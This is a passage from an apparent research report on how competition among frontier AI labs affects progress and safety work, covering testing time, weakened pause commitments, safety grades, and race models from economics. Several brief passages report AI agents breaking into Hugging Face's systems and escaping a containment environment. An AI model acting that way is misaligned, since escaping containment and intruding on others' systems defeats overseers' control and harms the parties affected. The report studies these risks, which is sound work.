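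Anthropic also sped up over the same months. Its best score rose from 150.0 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of about 23 points a year, compared with a rate of about 14 in the previous half-year. Something that helped both companies, such as AI that could do more of their programming, would explain this at least as well as OpenAI's alarm. Google gained only 4 points in the nine months after Gemini 3. The figures also depend on the starting point. OpenAI's October model was about 2 points below Epoch's trend line, so some of the later gain was a return to the trend. Rivalry probably contributed to OpenAI's faster progress over the winter, but it is unclear by how much.

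Companies can also react to competitors by lowering prices. OpenAI charges 20 percent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and its launch announcement compares the new model with Anthropic's on cost almost as often as on quality. Price competition slowed innovation in Goettler and Gordon's processor simulation, but investors' money may protect AI companies from that effect for now.

### The United States and China

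No Chinese model has led the index. One way to measure the gap is to take the best Chinese model at a given time and find the first American model that scored at least as high.

| Chinese model | Score | Released | First American model to match it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 125.3 | June 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
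| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

Chinese companies caught up quickly in 2024 and have mostly stayed four to seven months behind since. R1's one-month gap was an exception. It came just after reasoning models were invented, when o1 had been out for only weeks. The gap did not stay near a month, as it should have if Chinese companies had become lasting close rivals at that point.

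Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind on average, or about 8 points. Most of the best open models are Chinese, but some leading Chinese models are closed, so this isn't quite a comparison of China and the United States. The true gap may be larger, because Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would raise their scores more than their usefulness. ChinaTalk's estimate of about seven months, plus two for unreleased American models, is a reasonable upper figure.

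Copying is part of the reason the gap is so small. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports that American companies and government representatives have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. The rapid rise in Chinese scores is therefore poor evidence that competition between the two countries speeds up the frontier.

NDTV also cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese AI companies in September 2026. NDTV's own count for five American companies that month is at least 10 to 12, including variants and updates. If the two counts used similar rules, the American companies released more models each, while China had more companies releasing them. Neither count measures quality, and a company that releases three sizes of one model adds three to the count even if none of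 them improves on the best earlier models.

Ten competing Chinese companies have not taken the lead from two or three American ones, which suggests that additional rivals do little to make up for a shortage of chips.

Chinese companies can put pressure on the leaders without overtaking them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on an ordinary gaming computer were a year or less behind the frontier. If customers can get last year's best performance almost for free, a leader cannot earn much for long from a model that has stopped improving. It has to keep making better models or offer something else, such as services that work well with a customer's other software. A laggard that can copy quickly may therefore push a leader to keep improving, even when the laggard has no realistic chance of taking the lead. But if copies arrive too soon, a lead is worth less, as in the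 processor simulation, and investors may be less willing to fund the next model.

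## Safety testing and commitments under competition

A company that wants to respond quickly to a rival's new model can save time by testing its own model less. If competition has had this effect on AI, testers should have had less time after February 2024, when OpenAI lost the lead it had held since releasing GPT-4. Companies should also have weakened their safety commitments and given their safety teams less money, staff and computing power.

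### Testing time

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety testing. It had no close rival at the time. In April 2025, after the lead had passed between companies five times, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days for safety tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarizes the report, quotes a tester who thought the company should be "more cautious, not less". Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons.

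The two figures may measure slightly different things. The six months included time that OpenAI spent fixing problems in GPT-4, while the figure in days seems to be how long testers had with a model that was almost ready. OpenAI replied that it used automated tools and tested "near final" versions, so the released model could differ from the tested one. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind acknowledged very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests.

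Smaller steps between models could justify some of the cut in testing time. OpenAI's next leading model, o3, came out that same month and scored at least 3.4 points above o1, the company's previous best, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had scored about 7 points above GPT-3.5. If testing time had shrunk in proportion to these gains, testers would have had nearly three months. This estimate is crude because a small overall gain can include a dangerous new ability. But to cut three months to a week, automation would have had to make testing about twelve times as fast.

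Automation has helped with testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, alongside slower checks by experts. Anthropic has since automated attacks on its safeguards against biological weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the automated system met the goal of finding at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic judged this result itself, and it covers only one kind of safeguard. The result also came 18 months after the complaints from OpenAI's testers, so it is weak evidence that automation could have replaced those testers in 2025.

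OpenAI has probably slowed down again since July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before employees can use a model for practical work and another before public release, and acknowledges that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The first review addresses a criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which had advised OpenAI in July to assess a model's risks before broad internal use rather than after. But the leading companies don't seem to publish how many days testers had with each model, so it is unclear whether testers again get weeks or months.

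Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety report about three weeks after releasing it. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its safety report about six weeks later. These companies may have done the tests on time, but outsiders could not check them until the models were already in use.

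### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for models with dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the competitor's).

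The reasoning seems to be that withholding a dangerous ability does little good once anyone can get it elsewhere. That is often true, but it makes the third condition easy to meet, because after one company has released an unprotected model, a second one with weak protection adds much less risk. The clause also lets the least careful competitor set the standard, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one will be careless. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when, according to its *Path to Astra*, a model's hacking ability required stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI had announced a rewrite of the framework.

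Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with weaker promises that depend on competitors. The table summarizes the new promises from an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The last row is not in the policy but follows from the others.

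| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Every competitor with a similar model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
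| A close competitor cannot show that the risk is contained | No |

The first two promises apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018–2024. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which suggests the company is near that point, although METR may have used a different baseline.

Anthropic does not have a clear lead while OpenAI is level with it, so the promise in the first row does not bind it now. The promise in the second row becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor with such a model independently has an 80 percent chance of having strong protection, the chance that the condition is met falls from 80 percent with one competitor to 33 percent with five. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about all five.

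Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If it paused while others went ahead with weak protection, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it could no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company with a product to sell, and it depends on the assumption that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies more careful. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so it loosened the promise because of what it expected competitors to do.

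The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This could help explain why Anthropic changed the policy, and the timing fits. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this was getting harder to rule out confidently. The old policy might soon have required those measures or a pause even if no competitor had been close.

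Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always have revised its commitments, and that it had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Whether a promise is firm or conditional still matters, because a company that has to announce a retreat from a firm promise damages its reputation somewhat, while a company with a conditional promise only has to decide that the condition does not apply.

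Later revisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* have restored a little of what the company gave up. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought best. Version 3.2 allowed a trust that helps oversee the company to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The July version keeps the conditions about competitors but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic delayed training its next model that autumn, although no clause about competitors required it to.

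The Future of Life Institute finds that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. In these documents, companies describe how competition reduces what they are willing to promise. Their actual behavior may be better or worse than the documents suggest.

### Staff, money and computing power

No leading AI company seems to publish regular figures for the staff, money or computing power it devotes to safety. Any of these could have fallen since 2024, or risen by a large amount, without outsiders noticing.

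The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Competition may have contributed, since OpenAI made the pledge when no rival model matched GPT-4 and disbanded the team less than three months after losing the lead. But Leike described problems over the few months before he left, and a bitter dispute over the company's leadership had also occurred between the pledge and the team's end.

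The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had obtained by mid-2023 and did not grow as OpenAI obtained more. If OpenAI's supply grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent. That is a substantial amount of computing for a company short of chips. However, the overhead comes from monitoring models at work, while the 2023 pledge of 20 percent was for research into making future models safe, so the two figures don't show whether OpenAI's total computing for safety has grown.

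Data on safety staffing are just as incomplete. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Only China's Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic listed several teams, but neither said how many people worked on them. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by December 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves took people away from capability work, so they are better evidence of a change in priorities than new hiring would be. But without knowing the size of the company's technical staff, we can't tell what share of it works on safety. Business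 Standard reports that in September Jon Benton, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, thought AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

Money for safety work is also coming from outside the companies' research budgets. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year, but it has not committed a fixed part of either sum to safety.

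### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. In the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators such as tests for dangerous abilities, whistleblower protections and support for regulation. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a survey, and five replied. A company's final score is the average of its six area scores, on the American scale where an A is 4.0.

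The table shows three of the four editions. The 2024 grades come from IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
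| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | F | 0.33 |

The leading companies got better grades in 2026 than in 2024, even though the lead was contested throughout that time. Their grades have changed little since the winter. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C looks like noise, since its score is only 0.02 below the C+ cutoff. The companies closest to the frontier have the best grades, and most of those further behind have the worst. One possible reason is that followers have the least time and money to spare for anything but catching up. Another is that the leaders are richer and publish more.

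These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and often cannot distinguish poor safety work from poor transparency. xAI's grade fell to an F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, so the drop may reflect worse safety work or only less disclosure.

Some indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety work. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Small score changes between editions are hard to interpret because the 2026 edition added indicators for military use and company responses to serious incidents, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores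 do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

An unchanged grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company's safety work hasn't changed, even if the grading is fair. The experts are supposed to apply absolute standards, but they may reasonably expect more of a company whose models can now break into computer systems, so a company could double its safety work and get the same C+. No company had a grade above D+ in 2026 for what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Fortune (2025) reported only Ds and Fs in this area in the previous edition.

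### How competition raises standards

Companies copy each other's safeguards as well as each other's models. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google, Meta and xAI later adopted similar frameworks. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the result to Anthropic's written constitution for its models. OpenAI also agreed to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators employee-level access.

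Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard, in the third row of the earlier table, would make this copying a rule. The promise applies only when the safeguard costs Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, so cheap improvements should spread quickly and expensive ones slowly or not at all. Companies can also copy a competitor that weakens its commitments. Anthropic added its conditions about competitors ten months after OpenAI did, but it gives its own reasons for them.

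Safety can also help to sell a model. A business that lets an AI agent into its systems has good reason to pay for one that follows instructions and resists hackers, but much less reason to pay for tests that make sure the model won't help a stranger build a biological weapon. Market competition should therefore do more to improve the kinds of safety that customers can see for themselves than to reduce hidden dangers.

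Companies sometimes accept losses for safety even when they face competition. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends his company's record by listing choices such as very strict filters on questions about biology, the delayed release of Claude Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly. He also reports a critic's list of choices that put competition ahead of safety, including the new scaling policy and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may give up some advantages for safety while still trying to stay ahead.

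Safety reports have become longer. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was about 60 pages, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than 60 pages on a single threat, that its models might work against people's intentions. Much of that length comes from breaking the argument into separate claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Critics can then find the weak step more easily, although a long report can still rest on rushed tests.

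The law now requires some of this work. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for such rules. Unlike a voluntary promise, a legal duty that applies to every competitor removes the advantage of skipping the work.

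These laws mostly require companies to have procedures and disclose them, and largely let the companies decide how long and difficult the tests are. The Future of Life Institute says five companies' frameworks became fuller as the deadlines approached, but some still lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

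### Is safety work shrinking or falling behind?

Companies monitor their models more, write longer reports and assign more people to safety work than they did in 2023, so the evidence does not show that the total amount of safety work has fallen. But testing time per model had fallen sharply at OpenAI by 2025, and several companies have weakened their promises to pause or made them conditional. Competition is a likely cause of both changes, and Anthropic names it as the cause of the second.

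Safety work has probably grown more slowly than the need for it. Safety and capability can't be measured in a common unit, but companies' ability to rule out dangers can be compared over time. In February 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to rule them out, and its assessments depended more on subjective judgement than it liked. In July OpenAI found that its agents had escaped from an environment meant to contain them. By September, according to Business Standard, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all expressed concern that AI might be advancing too quickly for safety measures to keep up. They have commercial reasons to want their competitors to slow down, but the incidents at their own companies make the concern more credible.

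Close competition cannot be the only influence on how much safety work companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic added their most expensive safeguards in the second half of 2026, when the gap between them was about as small as it had ever been. The incidents that summer seem to have changed their behaviour more than the size of anyone's lead did, much as fatal accidents changed behaviour in the space race.

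## What models and experiments say about adding competitors

The number of close rivals in AI has changed along with funding, research methods and public alarm, so nobody can isolate the effect of adding one more company. Mathematical models and laboratory games let researchers change the number of competitors while keeping everything else the same, but the results depend on what they assume about the newcomer, such as whether it brings its own money and who suffers if its technology causes a disaster.

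### Patent races

Economists began with races that had a prize but no danger. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms competing for a prize that only the first to succeed receives. Each firm pays its whole research budget, x, at the start. A larger budget gives it a higher success rate, h, but the date of success is still random. If its rivals' rates add up to a, the firm's expected profit is

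W × h ÷ (a + h + r) − x

where W is the value of the prize and r is the yearly discount rate. A new rival raises a, so the firm is less likely to get anything for its money. Once two firms are racing, each additional firm therefore makes all of them spend less. The first success still comes sooner on average, because the newcomer adds more research than the others cut, as long as firms respond only mildly to each other's budgets.

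In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), firms instead pay for research as they go and stop when anyone succeeds. Leaving out fixed costs, a firm's expected profit is then (W × h − x) ÷ (a + h + r), where W is the value of winning, h is the firm's rate of success, x is its rate of spending, a is its rivals' combined rate of success, and r is the interest rate. A new rival still makes each firm less likely to win, but it also shortens the time the firm has to pay for research and makes going slowly riskier. Each firm now spends at a higher rate when a rival joins.

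The table gives an example of each model. In each example, a firm must spend four times as much to double its success rate, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the prize is large enough that two firms would each have a success rate of 0.2 a year. Spending per firm is set at 100 when there are two firms.

| Firms | Spending per firm, paid at the start | Average wait for first success | Spending per firm, paid as they go | Average wait for first success |
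|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2.5 years | 100 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 86 | 1.8 years | 131 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 62 | 1.3 years | 157 | 0.8 years |

AI companies' costs partly fit both models. A company has to commit to a data centre years in advance, but it pays salaries month by month. Neither model fits well, though, because AI companies don't stop spending when a rival releases a better AI system.

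In all the models, more rivals bring the first success sooner, which is good theoretical support for the claim about firms. But in these models every newcomer brings its own money, the firms don't copy each other, and they never run short of a shared resource such as chips. The extra speed is also expensive. When firms pay at the start, five of them succeed about 15 months sooner than two do, but spend about 55 percent more in total.

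### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which teams get ahead by giving up safety. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

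Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be.

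The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5. When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest skill to the highest. When μ is 4, skill matters much more.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
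| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams makes the race safer only when skill matters a great deal and each team knows its own skill but not the others'. Then only unskilled teams take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be unskilled when there are more teams. In this example, the improvement is small and appears only when the risk is already about 5 percent or less.

When everyone's skill is public, the best team only needs to move fast enough to discourage the second-best, so its safety depends on the gap between them. That gap averages μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. Extra teams add danger by making it more likely that the top two are close. A fifth company far behind the leaders would not add to the danger. Two companies as close as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026 would be at risk even without other rivals. The model has no dates, so it can't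 show whether adding teams would end the race sooner.

In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relax this assumption in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft. If a small lead only improves a team's odds, teams gain less by cutting safety, so they cut it less. Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing rivals' skill makes the race more dangerous, at least when enmity is high. In the later model, this knowledge raises the risk only when small leads are decisive. Otherwise it lowers the risk, because many teams learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

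The other assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are also dangerous, the risk rises, because each team relies on the others to be careful and the weaker teams take more risks. Emery and colleagues study only two competitors, so it is unclear how much more dangerous extra teams would make a less decisive race. Frontier AI has been that kind of race so far, since companies have repeatedly lost and regained the lead.

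### Racing for a prize of negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which the industry's total resources stay fixed as the number of firms grows. Each firm splits its share between safety and trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. With more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

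This supports the claim about speed even when a newcomer brings no extra money. However, dividing the chips also leaves each company with fewer of them, so the industry could slow down even if every company put a larger share of its resources into speed.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, for example, that winning without a catastrophe is worth 100 to a firm, and a catastrophe costs every firm 300, whoever causes it. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the expected value of winning is 80 − 60 = 20. At 40 percent, it is 60 − 120 = −60. But if an equally careless rival wins, the firm gets no prize and still faces the 40 percent risk of catastrophe, for an expected value of −120. The firm would therefore rather win than lose, although it would prefer that nobody build AGI. The expected value of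 winning turns negative when the risk passes 25 percent, and adding firms raises the risk toward that point.

Dziuda gives the same reason in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions on development. They could also have simpler reasons, such as believing their own company would be more careful than its rivals.

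*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) also describes a race that continues despite a negative expected value, because the firms share the ruin. Tan argues that the race stops only if a firm has to bear the cost of the ruin it causes, and calculates how much private liability that would take. But a firm can't pay more in damages than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to enforce them.

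In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, the prize is worth protecting, so a firm with more resources has good reason to invest in safety as well as speed. Above that number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives, presumably because firms use them mainly to beat each other. Limiting chips could therefore make AI less safe in an industry with few firms, even though it would slow development. The critical number depends on how valuable the prize is and how bad the catastrophe would be. Nobody has measured either, so it is hard to say whether the AI industry is above or below it.

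### How much delay a laboratory will accept

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers on the effect of adding AI laboratories. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them.

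Moving more slowly gives safety research more time, so in the main version of the model each month of delay reduces the total danger. A laboratory accepts another month only if this reduction is large enough. Gan calls the minimum reduction the hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + k × (N − 1) × P ÷ (P + N × B)

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. P is the prize for commercial leadership, B is what a laboratory would be worth without the prize, and k measures how much finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning.

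The term N × r arises because a laboratory that slows down alone removes only its own share of the danger. With three laboratories, slowing down has to be three times as effective before one will do it alone. The rest of the formula reflects competition for the prize, since a month's delay by one laboratory gives each rival a better chance of winning.

Gan sets the prize at three times B, k at 7.5 percent and r at 0.25 percent a month. With three laboratories, the first part of the hurdle is 0.75 percent and the contest part is 7.5 × 2 × 3/6 = 7.5 percent, which add up to about 8.3 percent a month.

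| Laboratories | N × r | Contest part | Hurdle | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

If three laboratories followed a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would wait another month even if doing so reduced the danger by only 0.25 percent. They would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The delay is so long partly because the model ignores the income the laboratories would lose by waiting and the benefits their customers would miss.

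In the model, adding a third laboratory shortens the period by nearly ten months, and adding a fourth shortens it by only about three more. A fifth makes no difference, because the laboratories already put as much as they can into capability research. Research also has diminishing returns, so nearly doubling its share of computing power saves little time.

Gan assumes that three racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, then chooses k to produce that result. None of these figures is therefore an estimate of how fast AI companies will go. The model can suggest how the laboratories' speed would change under other conditions, but it can't show that competition caused that speed. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25 percent instead of 75, a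 common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of k produces the assumed speed.

The effect of adding laboratories also depends on how Gan counts the danger. In the table, the total danger at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are, so each added laboratory reduces the others' shares. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the contest part of the hurdle is 6.8 percent for two laboratories, 7.5 for three, 7.2 for four and 6.8 for five. In that case, adding a fourth laboratory makes each one race slightly less hard, but the total danger still rises because there are more laboratories.

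The resemblance between this peak at three and the levelling-off among disk-drive makers is a coincidence. A head start helps a laboratory less when it has many rivals, because it is unlikely to win anyway. With a larger prize, the peak occurs at a higher number of laboratories. If the prize were 15 times B instead of 3 times, the contest part would peak at five.

Both versions assume that every newcomer brings a full set of chips, so the industry's total supply grows with the number of companies. The speed in the table is therefore closer to the effect of a rich newcomer entering than to the effect of regulators splitting one company into two.

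### Restraint and openness in Gan's model

If one of three laboratories slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to more safety.

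When one laboratory slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if P ÷ B is greater than N × (N − 2), where P is the prize and N is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories any prize is large enough, but with three it must be more than 3 times B, with four more than 8 times and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. A careful company that slows down is therefore less likely to get its rivals to do the same when there are many competitors.

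Safety requirements help less when laboratories respond by doing more capability research. If each of the three laboratories must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, they raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking computing power away from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if they also followed a common rule on speed. Agreements that cover safety but not speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, have this weakness.

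Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so hurrying would not improve any laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to consider the danger at every laboratory, not just its own.

Gan acknowledges that companies could delay publication or keep their best findings secret, and that foreign rivals could use whatever was published. The model also assumes that pooled research advances the shared technology no faster than an average laboratory would advance its own. But real laboratories could build on each other's discoveries, as they did after Google published the transformer. Openness would then give each laboratory less reason to hurry but make its research more productive, so the field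 might still speed up.

### When two firms can pause together

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, and in Gan's, laboratories keep a fixed research share, so neither can respond when a rival changes speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can move. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits.

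Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race, and safety advances at half their top speed. If both slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 10 percent a year and there is no risk of disaster. If racing brings a constant risk, both do better by slowing down whenever that risk is more than 10 percent a year. Neither firm could gain a lead by speeding up alone, because the other would see it immediately and could follow, so they are in effect choosing between racing together and slowing down together.

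The result depends on how dangerous racing is. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. When the danger is intermediate, pacing and racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that pauses while its rival races loses customers without escaping the danger. In that range, an agreement might work without penalties, just by changing the firms' expectations. When the danger is high, racing is no longer stable, because the leading firm would pause to let safety research catch up even if its rival kept going.

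Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals is dangerous, but teams in their model cannot respond to each other, so the leader uses the information only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. When firms can respond, information lets them catch up with a rival that breaks away. AI companies can respond to each other, but they also keep unreleased systems secret, so they fall between the two models.

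The model includes only two firms, so it can't predict how a third would change the outcome. A newcomer that was far behind and had little to lose might be less willing to wait for safety research.

### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also earned more points. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won a prize but could lose everything. The probability of that loss depended on how often the winner had chosen the unsafe move. For a winner who had always chosen it, the probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the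 game.

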